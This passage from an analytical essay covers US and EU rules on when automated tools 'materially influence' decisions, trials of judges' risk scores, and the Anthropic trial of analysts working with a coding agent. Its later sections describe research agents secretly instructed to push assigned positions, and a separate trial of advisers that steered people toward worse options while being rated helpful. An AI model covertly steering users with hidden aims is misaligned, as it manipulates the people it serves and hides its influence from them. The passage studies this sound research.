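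A regulator can apply this test before anyone deploys the model. The test can give early warning about capability, but using it to measure power would commit the vehicle fallacy, because computing is only a resource.

The Act's second test starts from a list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage risks and design the systems so that they can keep logs and people can oversee them. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. The exemption can cover a system that performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment. Colorado has also used a test of material influence.

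Under the AI Act, an agency cannot keep its credit score out of the high-risk category by describing it as preparation for a lender's decision, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The CJEU rejected the same argument about preparation in SCHUFA's case. The Act may not cover a points table that people drew up entirely by hand, since its definition of an AI system excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

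If a system does not profile anyone, its provider assesses the system's influence before putting it on the market and has to document the result. No refusal rates exist at that stage, so the provider would have to predict whether its customers will behave like Aller or like Weser. A system that qualifies for the exemption at one could have great influence at the other.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on listed uses such as credit scoring, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Borrowers can already invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

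## Colorado's test of material influence on decisions

The European test is whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. Colorado has written two tests of its own in two years. Its 2024 AI act would have applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people. The legislature repealed that act before it took effect and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to technology that "materially influences" such decisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

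### Two definitions of influence

The 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, used "substantial factor" in an unusually broad sense. An AI system's output qualified if it assisted in making a decision and was capable of altering the outcome, even if it did not alter it. For example, if a recruiter considered an AI system's score and then hired the person they would have hired anyway, the score was still a substantial factor because it could have changed the decision.

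The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an actual effect. An output materially influences a decision if it meets two conditions:

- It is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, that someone uses in making the decision.
- It affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people, narrowing the options or "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

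Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq, written when the new wording was still a proposal, concluded that it would be harder to meet than the old wording. How much harder is unclear, because the last example covers how people decide as well as what they decide. A ranking that changes the order in which a recruiter opens files arguably counts, even if the same person would have got the job without the ranking.

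The act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, as well as tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. It also excludes fraud prevention, advertising, and medical devices under federal oversight. Health-care providers in Colorado are mostly exempt, except as employers, so the act would impose few duties on a hospital like Kingsmead, even if its triage model strongly influenced the queue.

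The new duties are lighter than the old ones. According to Davis Polk, the legislature dropped several requirements, including risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. An employer that uses a covered tool must still tell applicants so beforehand. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then have false personal data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Vendors must document a tool's uses and known limitations, and both vendors and employers must keep records for three years.

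Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Employers and vendors usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. The act makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

A lawsuit may delay enforcement of Colorado's rules. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the constitutionality of the 2024 act in federal court in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice intervened on its side. Holland & Knight (2026) connects the case to a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump singled out the Colorado act as excessive state regulation. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to a stay of enforcement on 27 April, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that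 the case could also postpone the act's replacement. On 3 December, the recruiting consultant Staney reported in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) that a court order still suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

### What the attorney general's rules presume

The legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by rule. His office published draft rules on 11 August after a round of informal comments, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for deciding when an output is too minor to count as a material influence.

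Under Standard 1, an output is too minor only if its impact on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental. An output with a larger impact counts even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output is too minor if it is "not a substantial factor", and it may fail to qualify as one if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The repealed 2024 act also used the term "substantial factor", but to nearly the opposite effect. It covered any output that could alter a decision, whereas Standard 2 can exclude an output that did alter one if another factor weighed much more.

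Suppose an employer gives an interview 80% of the weight and an AI score 20%. Ana gets 80 points for her interview and 60 from the AI system, and Ben gets 78 and 90. Ana would have won on the interview alone, but Ben wins by 80.4 to 76. The AI score changed who got the job, so it easily passes Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role because it had four times the weight.

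Under both standards, the state would presume material influence if a ranking, score or recommendation concerned the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it (or it filtered what they saw), and the decision agreed with it. The employer could then try to rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it could do this by proving, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, rebuttal depended on whether the decision-maker had reviewed other substantial information and had the authority and knowledge to decide for themselves. Byte Back (2026) suggested that Standard 2 would make it easier to argue that a tool falls outside the act.

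Standard 1's evidence measures influence better, for the same reason that the loan officers' provisional decisions do. Proof that someone read the whole file shows only that they could have formed their own view, because they may have read every page with the score already in mind.

Weiser's office chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce but objected to the presumption. He argued that it "conflates correlation with causation" because a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds would trigger it. He is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence, since the bank had 97% agreement but a degree of 0.09. He asked the office to replace the agreement condition with the criteria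 for independent review.

The rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November, as Staney quotes them, seem to drop the condition, which broadens the presumption. It now applies if the output concerns the person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. A decision that departs from the output now counts as evidence for the employer. The employer can also show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information, had the authority and expertise to do so, and had "the time reasonably necessary". The rules were not yet final in early December.

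In an example from the adopted rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The state presumes that the score mattered, but the manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence.

### The tests in New York City and California

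New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules read this narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer does one of three things with its score, ranking or other simplified output:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
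- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

An employer using such a tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. It must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

California's regulations on automated decision-making apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.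 Unlike Colorado's act, the regulations also exempt many smaller businesses, such as those with revenue under about $28 million that do not handle or sell much personal data.

California requires more of a business above its threshold than Colorado does. The business must explain the system before using it and generally offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. An exception applies to hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job and that don't unlawfully discriminate.

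### A tool that ranks 200 applicants

Suppose a large company uses the same software to hire in Denver, New York and Los Angeles. In each city, 200 people apply for a job, and the software ranks them. The recruiter reads the top 20 applications and invites ten of those applicants to interview. The 180 applicants ranked lower get a rejection letter, although nobody has opened their applications.

All four tests cover those 180 rejections. Colorado's 2024 act required only that the ranking be capable of altering the outcome, and it was. The 2026 act requires that the ranking actually affect the outcome, which it did by narrowing the recruiter's options. New York's rules apply because the company relied on the ranking alone, and California's apply because no human took part.

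California's rules may not cover the ten applicants whom the recruiter rejected, because a person read and analysed their applications. In Colorado, the company could try to show that the recruiter judged them independently. The same software can therefore meet a threshold for one applicant but not for another.

Now suppose the recruiter reads all 200 applications, with the rank at the top of each, and again invites ten people.

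| Test | Recruiter reads the top 20 | Recruiter reads all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Covered, because the ranking could alter the outcome | Covered for the same reason |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Covered, because the ranking excludes 180 people | Presumed covered unless the company proves an independent review |
| New York City | Covered, because nothing else counts for the 180 | Covered only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter |
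| California | Covered, because no human takes part in the 180 rejections | Not covered if the recruiter understands the ranking, analyses the files and can depart from it |

Reading every file may put the tool outside three of the four laws, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the tool's influence. The company could test this on old applications by shuffling the ranks at random. After shuffling, the top 20 applicants are no better on average than the rest, so any advantage they have comes from their rank. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 and invites ten, the chance of an interview is 50% for those 20 and zero for everyone else, so the ranking's degree of power over interviews is 0.50.

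Suppose that when the recruiter reads all 200 files, eight of the ten invitations still go to the shuffled top 20. Those candidates then have a 40% chance of an invitation, against about 1% for the other 180, who receive two invitations, so the degree is 0.39. The ranking has kept more than three-quarters of its power even though the recruiter has read ten times as many files. The company would need to repeat the test on many batches, since a difference of one or two invitations could be due to chance. A recruiter who finds weak candidates at the top may also stop trusting the ranks, which would make the tool look less powerful than it is.

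### Staying below the threshold

Each threshold gives employers a reason to rearrange the process on paper, most easily by adding a reviewer. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each of the 200 files finishes in a little over an hour, and the company can say that a human looked at every file. California's conditions are meant to exclude such a reviewer, but a regulator would have to prove that someone who had the file open did not analyse it. Colorado puts the burden of proof on the employer, and its condition about time makes 20 seconds difficult to defend.

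In New York, an employer can change whether the law applies by changing the weights. If the ranking counts for 34% and an application form and a skills test for 33% each, the ranking outweighs every other criterion and the law applies. If the employer lowers the ranking to 32% and raises the other two to 34% each, the law no longer applies, although almost every applicant would get the same result.

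A vendor's description of a tool as advisory does little to help an employer in Colorado, because the tool's recommendations can still materially influence a decision. The description may help the vendor, which has to document the tool only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed it to influence such decisions. This can also hurt a rejected applicant, because the employer has to pass on details of the data only to the extent that the vendor has supplied them.

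Software that summarises applications is harder to classify. Colorado's exclusion for summaries does not cover a tool that also ranks people. The August drafts would also have counted any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", so a summary that calls someone inexperienced might qualify. But a summary with no score or opinion can still influence a recruiter by omitting an applicant's best qualification.

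An honest employer that decides its recruiters rely too much on a ranking should give the ranking less weight and have people read more files. An evasive employer may take the same steps and produce similar paperwork. Only comparing decisions made with and without the ranking would distinguish the two employers.

New York's experience shows how little outsiders can learn when employers decide for themselves whether a law applies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers in early 2024. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have concluded that a recruiter's discretion kept their tools below the law's threshold, so the low numbers do not prove that they broke the law. Employers do not have to publish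 that conclusion, so the investigators could not tell which explanation was right.

The city's own enforcement found little more. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints about these tools in the two years to June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Complaints are a poor way to detect violations here, because applicants who got no notice have no reason to suspect that software ranked them.

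### Narrow tests and broad ones

Businesses want a threshold they can check in advance. New York's threshold comes closest to this, at least for an employer that writes down its weights. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's and that companies working in several states would face conflicting rules. Crenshaw objected that the attorney general had published no figures on compliance costs and would finish the rules only shortly before they took effect. He asked for at least twelve months to prepare. The attorney general has so far offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

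Crenshaw also argued that the presumption weakens the incentive for human review. A company that pays recruiters to read every file may stop doing so if the law treats it the same as a company that lets the software choose. This would be a strong objection to the 2024 act, under which careful review made no difference to coverage, but it is weaker against the 2026 rules, which let an employer avoid the duties by proving that the review was real.

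His proposal to exempt fixed rules, such as cut-offs and eligibility checks, is harder to defend. He reasons that such tools have no discretion of their own. That is true of a lender's cut-off of 600 points, and it was true of Robodebt's averaging formula. A person chose each rule, but the people it affects need to know about it just as much as they would if the tool had discretion.

The case for a broad test is that automated tools can influence decisions in ways nobody outside the company can see. The applicant ranked 150th does not know that there was a ranking, and a recruiter who reads all 200 files may not notice how much the ranks influenced the choice. In October, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations urged Colorado to strengthen its rules. Broad coverage is also less burdensome than it would have been under the 2024 act, because the main duties are now to inform people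 and reconsider some decisions. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives an example of a sufficient description of a tool's role, which tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with their interviewers' scores. A company that knows how it makes decisions can write such a description with little effort.

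Given these duties, Colorado's low threshold with a rebuttable presumption seems the better design, because the employer has the records and the applicant has only a rejection letter. The German presumption about credit scores had the same rationale. The adopted rules would measure influence better if they gave the most weight to judgements that people record before they see the system's output.

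Colorado may still end up with New York's problem, because the act does not require employers to report when they classify a tool as too minor to count. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has filed and how many chances to correct a violation it has offered, but these figures will not show how many employers have classified tools this way.

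## How far advice moves judges and analysts

Colorado's law applies only if a system affected a decision, but it does not require employers to compare decisions made with and without the system. Researchers have made this comparison in American courts, where many judges see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The scores had a modest effect on most judges' decisions. Advice had a larger effect in a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. A coin flip determined what an AI agent would recommend to professional data analysts, and the agent's advice changed their choices by 72 percentage points.

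### Kentucky and Virginia

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what conditions. The judge may set cash bail, a sum the defendant has to deposit to be released. Reformers hoped risk scores would lead judges to release more people who posed little danger. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) warned that the effects of these scores "depend crucially on how judges use them".

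The Intercept (2020) reports on the law professor Megan Stevenson's study of what happened after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in 2011. In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. But more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways", and a researcher at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy also noticed them overriding the tool. Because the tool's influence changed while judges' formal authority stayed the same, estimates of that influence should state the period they cover.

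A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. In Kentucky, one of those changes was the mandate. Judges who know the legislature wants more releases may grant more of them whatever the score. The larger rise among people with low and moderate scores is some evidence that the scores mattered, though judges who had become more lenient for other reasons would probably have released the same people first.

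In Virginia, judges see a risk score when they sentence people for some felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but that the scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The 2019 version of the paper explains how both could be true, since judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores.

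Averages and totals can hide a score's influence on sentencing, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. If a score adds three months to the sentences of 50 people and takes three months off the sentences of another 50, the average sentence and the prison population stay the same, even though the score has changed how long 100 people spend in prison.

Virginia's judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggested to Stevenson and Doleac that the judges had aims the algorithm left out. Age is the clearest example. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the score suggests may accept the prediction and still think a teenager deserves less blame. As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

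### Two trials with real defendants

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing court and of committing a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and it flags defendants at higher risk of committing a violent offence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these ratings into a recommendation.

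Dane County in Wisconsin tested the PSA over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Court employees numbered cases in the order they arrived and calculated the score for each one. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how they gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The judge could accept, modify or ignore its recommendation. Case numbers were unrelated to how dangerous defendants were, so the two groups should have differed only by chance. The printout had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

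*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the Dane County data to examine whether the recommendations made judges more accurate in choosing between cash bail and release on a signature. The recommendations did not improve accuracy, and following the score alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the same data to develop better recommendation rules. Better rules would achieve little, however, if judges seldom change a decision because of the recommendation.

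The result may also depend on which judges are studied and how they respond to a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated additional judges, gave each a share of the Dane County cases, and had them follow the recommendation in some cases where the real judge had not. Such differences in how judges respond can shift the estimated average effect, so an estimate from one courthouse may not hold in another.

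*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a newer trial in four Utah counties, using only each person's first arrest during the study. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw each defendant's PSA. Judges decided without a hearing, from a file containing the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, the results of any criminal-record search the judge chose to run, and, in about half of the cases, the PSA.

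Imai and colleagues sort the cases by the PSA's recommendation and the judge's decision. Among judges who did not see the score, 13.3% of all cases were ones in which the PSA favoured release without cash bail and the judge granted it. In another 52.7%, the PSA favoured release but the judge did not grant it. The judges therefore released 13.3 out of every 66.0 people whom the PSA would have released, or about 20%. The same arithmetic gives the other figures:

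| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, where the PSA favoured release | 20% | 28% |
| Released, where the PSA opposed release | 15% | 16% |
| Released, all cases | 18% | 24% |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 42% | 48% |

Seeing the PSA recommend release made judges about 8 percentage points more likely to release a defendant, a difference far larger than chance would be likely to produce in a trial of this size. Seeing it recommend against release had no clear effect. The PSA therefore had detectable power over judges only when it recommended release. The effect is limited to the judge's decision, and a defendant whom the judge releases may still stay in jail because of other charges or an immigration case.

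The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the same judges decided cases with and without the PSA report. A judge who has seen hundreds of these reports may start to weigh criminal records much as the PSA does even when no report is attached, which would make the two groups of decisions more alike.

The score may have had more effect in Utah than in Dane County because Utah's judges had so little other information, while Dane County's judges made their decisions at a hearing. But the two places differ in many other ways, and neither trial varied how much the judge knew.

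### A coin flip for the agent's opinion

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when an AI agent writes the code and does the calculations, the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish cause and effect.

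All the participants had passed a test on causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. They spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that sold its members an advisory service. About 40% of the members had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it, and would expand it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to make four choices before they could calculate an answer:

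| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating costs |
| Method | Compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences |
| Farms covered | Only farms that joined | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |

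A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that no participant suspected that the agent's position was fixed in advance.

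The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have chosen its side about half the time, because the coin was equally likely to pick either option.

To apply Dahl's formula for degree, take the choice of yield per hectare. When the agent favours it, 86% choose it. When the agent favours yield per dollar, 86% choose that, so only 14% choose yield per hectare. The degree is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, the 72 points that Herdagdelen and colleagues report. For a coin-flip design, the general formula is:

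degree = 2 × (share who follow the advice) − 1

The formula gives 0 if half the people follow the advice and 1 if everyone does. It also works if the analysts are easier to move in one direction than the other. If 96% followed the agent towards yield per hectare and only 76% towards yield per dollar, the average would still be 86%, and the degree would be 0.96 − 0.24 = 0.72.

According to KIberblick, in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed with them. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's preference raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points.

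### From four choices to a recommendation

A coin flip also determined whether the agent favored expanding the service or ending it in the final recommendation. This preference had a weaker effect, changing the recommendation by an estimated 17 points (p = 0.069). If the preference had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The estimate is less precise than the one for the analytical choices because each participant made four of those choices and only one recommendation.

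Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but the p-value was 0.110, so the evidence is even weaker.

The agent could still have had considerable power over the recommendation, because the earlier choices could largely determine it. Suppose the service raises productivity by 5% on the farms that joined but would raise it by only 1% on the others. An analyst who studies only the farms that joined finds a gain of 5%, which is above the board's threshold. An analyst who studies the whole membership finds 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%, which is below it. Both calculations are correct, and the analysts would reach opposite recommendations without any further advice. Similarly, in the ambulance example, the draft specification had excluded most of the suppliers before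 the Albanian evaluation committee compared any bids.

The trial supports this explanation. The agent's four coin-flip preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues did not commit to this analysis in advance, and it covered at most 50 recommendations. Another trial would have to repeat the result before anyone relied on the exact figure.

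The main result is harder to dismiss as a coincidence, but the trial has other limits. KIberblick lists several that the researchers acknowledge: they told the agent to take a side, they used a single task with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third of the participants had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers also registered their plan publicly only after 17 participants had started.

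Ordinary agents have preferences even without secret instructions. When the researchers ran an agent without an assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts use such an agent, many may make the same choices in their studies, and a reader might mistake ten agreeing studies for ten independent confirmations. The computational social scientist Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, worries about a "monoculture" of decisions that would be prone to catastrophic failure. She also thinks companies could deliberately influence their staff by adding company values to every agent's instructions.

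### Why agreement and overrides mislead

Coin flips decided whether an analyst's agent favoured yield per hectare or yield per dollar, so the two groups of analysts were much alike in training, caution and taste. Chance could produce small differences between the groups, but only the agent's advice could plausibly explain a gap of 72 points.

Without the coin flips, an agreement rate of 86% would not have shown influence, for the same reason as with the loan tool. Override rates have the same defect. In Utah, judges who saw the PSA departed from its recommendation in 52% of cases and agreed with it in 48%. Judges who did not see it still made the decision it favoured in 42% of cases, so showing it to them raised agreement by only 6 points. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 52% as proof that the judges think for themselves, or the 48% as cases that the software decided.

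Even this 6-point rise may understate how many decisions the PSA changed. If it made some judges more lenient and annoyed others into being stricter, the effects would partly cancel out, as they did in Virginia's totals. A trial that compares groups can measure the net change in decisions but cannot identify which defendants' cases came out differently.

The Utah overrides show that the judges were stricter than the PSA. Judges who saw its recommendations rejected 72% of those for release but only 16% of those against. Judges who did not see them were also stricter, withholding release from 80% of the people the PSA would have recommended for release. A court can learn from a log of overrides whether its recommendation rules match its judges' views. To find out whether the recommendations influence the judges, it has to withhold or vary some of them.

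The trials in Dane County and Utah compared advice with no advice, which measures how much difference the tool makes to a court that could work without it. Anthropic's trial instead measured how far an adviser can swing a decision, by comparing advice for one option with advice for the other. It had no group working with a neutral agent. Another 11 analysts completed the task without AI, but they had chosen to do so and may differ from those who accepted an agent. The trial therefore cannot show whether the agent had more power to promote one option than to discourage the other.

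An employer or bank could use either design. Varying the advice is easier to justify when both options are defensible, as the analysts' were, than when one of them would deny somebody a loan. A research department could randomize which of two sound methods its agent suggests, tell the staff, and check every few months how often they follow its suggestions. Staff who know about the test might be more careful, so the department would probably measure less influence than an agent with an undisclosed preference would have.

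### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the participants accurately recalled most of their decisions. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that people who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

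According to 凤凰网, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called this classic subconscious manipulation, which is too strong a description. The agent made honest arguments for reasonable options, and someone who hears a good argument and adopts it has not necessarily been manipulated. People asked to justify a method also normally give reasons for it rather than say who suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues more carefully leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

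The problem is that the agent presented only one side, and the analysts' accounts obscured how much this mattered. An analyst who repeats a sound argument for yield per hectare may never have heard the equally sound argument for yield per dollar. The board would read a well-reasoned report in which a reviewer would find no errors, and would have no way of knowing that a different coin flip would probably have led to a different report.

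Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence. The same seems to be true of advice from other sources. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents relied on these prices as heavily as students did, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

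This weakens any rule that accepts a qualified reviewer as proof of independence. Colorado counts expertise, authority and enough time as evidence in an employer's favour, and Anthropic's analysts had the skill and authority to reject the agent's suggestions. According to KIberblick, the researchers similarly warn organisations that a signature on a recommendation is becoming less reliable evidence of independent judgement.

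The proposed remedies are sensible but unproven. The researchers suggest that agents should make the best case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. Turner recommends instructing an agent to point out choices that a competent analyst might make differently, and to explain why. Having analysts write down their view first would leave better evidence of the agent's influence but may do less to prevent it, since 60% of the analysts who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed.

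### Why the analysts moved further

The difference between 8 points in Utah and 72 points in Anthropic's trial is partly due to how the effects were measured. The Utah figure compares advice with no advice, while Anthropic's compares one piece of advice with its opposite. The Utah figure also includes every file in which the PSA favoured release, however clear the case, while Anthropic chose only questions on which experts could reasonably disagree. Similarly, the hypothetical bank's loan tool had a degree of 0.60 on borderline files but 0.09 on all files. Utah's researchers might find a much larger effect in the cases that judges found difficult, if they could identify them.

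The type of decision could also matter. Judges decide about bail every week and have firm habits, which Kentucky's judges went back to, whereas few analysts have strong feelings about how to weight farms. Lasser calls the analysts' task "relatively low-stakes" and "pretty value-neutral". She hypothesizes that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the advice fits their existing biases, but neither trial tested this.

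A trial published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 offers some indirect evidence of how far advice moves judges and analysts. In the trial, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers secretly aimed to promote an option worse than the best one available. These advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful. But the scenarios were invented, so the trial cannot show what participants would do with their own money.

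*Accountability* gives judges a reason to resist advice. The analysts had no such reason, because the cooperative they were advising did not exist. Newspapers may name a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody will find out if a judge sets bail for someone who would have been harmless. Fear of blame would explain why Utah's judges rejected so many recommendations for release and so few against it, though the same pattern would appear if they sincerely thought the PSA too lenient. No trial here assigned only some participants to answer for their decisions, so this explanation is untested.

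The two kinds of advice also differ in visibility. The judge receives the PSA as a separate document with a recommendation, and can reject it as a whole. The agent's preferences were spread over an hour of conversation, among code, charts and useful answers, and an analyst may not have noticed that "let's measure yield per hectare" was advice. This might explain why so few analysts mentioned the agent, but the researchers did not compare labelled advice with unlabelled advice.

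The *adviser's skill* may be the most important difference between a risk score and a conversational agent as AI improves. The PSA combines nine facts about a person into a few numbers and cannot answer a judge who asks why an old conviction should count. A conversational agent could inspect the data, produce arguments suited to the task and reply to objections. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave one of their advisers established influence tactics as well as its hidden aim, a step towards testing skill on its own. Nobody has yet compared a score with a conversational agent that makes the same recommendation to the same judges.

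An AI agent might have less influence on people with more expertise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and checked the agent's work, so they finished less of the test. The study was small and did not assign expertise at random. It also covered work in which mistakes can be identified. Checking for mistakes would not have helped Anthropic's analysts notice a one-sided choice between two sound methods.

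The gap could narrow or widen over time. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied less on scores as the years passed, perhaps because they became familiar with the tools' weaknesses or because official interest faded. Anthropic observed its analysts for only about an hour. After a year, they might learn to ask for the other side of the argument, or they might stop thinking about such choices.

A single trial could separate several of these explanations. Retired judges could decide the same closed bail files, with each file randomly assigned to come with a printed score, a written argument or an agent they could question. A coin flip would set the recommendation for each file, and it would be the same in all three forms. Half of the judges would also have to defend their decisions before a panel. Comparing how far the advice moved each group would show how much its influence depends on the adviser's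 skill and how much on accountability. However, retired judges who know that nobody will go to jail may defer more readily than they did on the bench.

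## Software agents with permissions, money and legal effect

A software agent with its own accounts, tools and budget can place an order or delete a file without waiting for anyone. Advice takes effect only if a person acts on it, and a judge can ignore a risk score just as an analyst can reject the method an agent suggests. The power of an agent that can act directly therefore depends less on persuasion and more on what it can access.

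Some of a software agent's power is visible in its settings before it acts. If a shop's checkout accepts price changes from the agent, the agent sets the price of a can of cola, and the degree of its power over that price is close to 1. The settings also show the scope of its power (prices but not wages, for example) and how much money it can spend.

Researchers have developed two formal measures of what an agent could do from its current position. Neither counts past actions, so both avoid the exercise fallacy.

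### Empowerment, counted in bits

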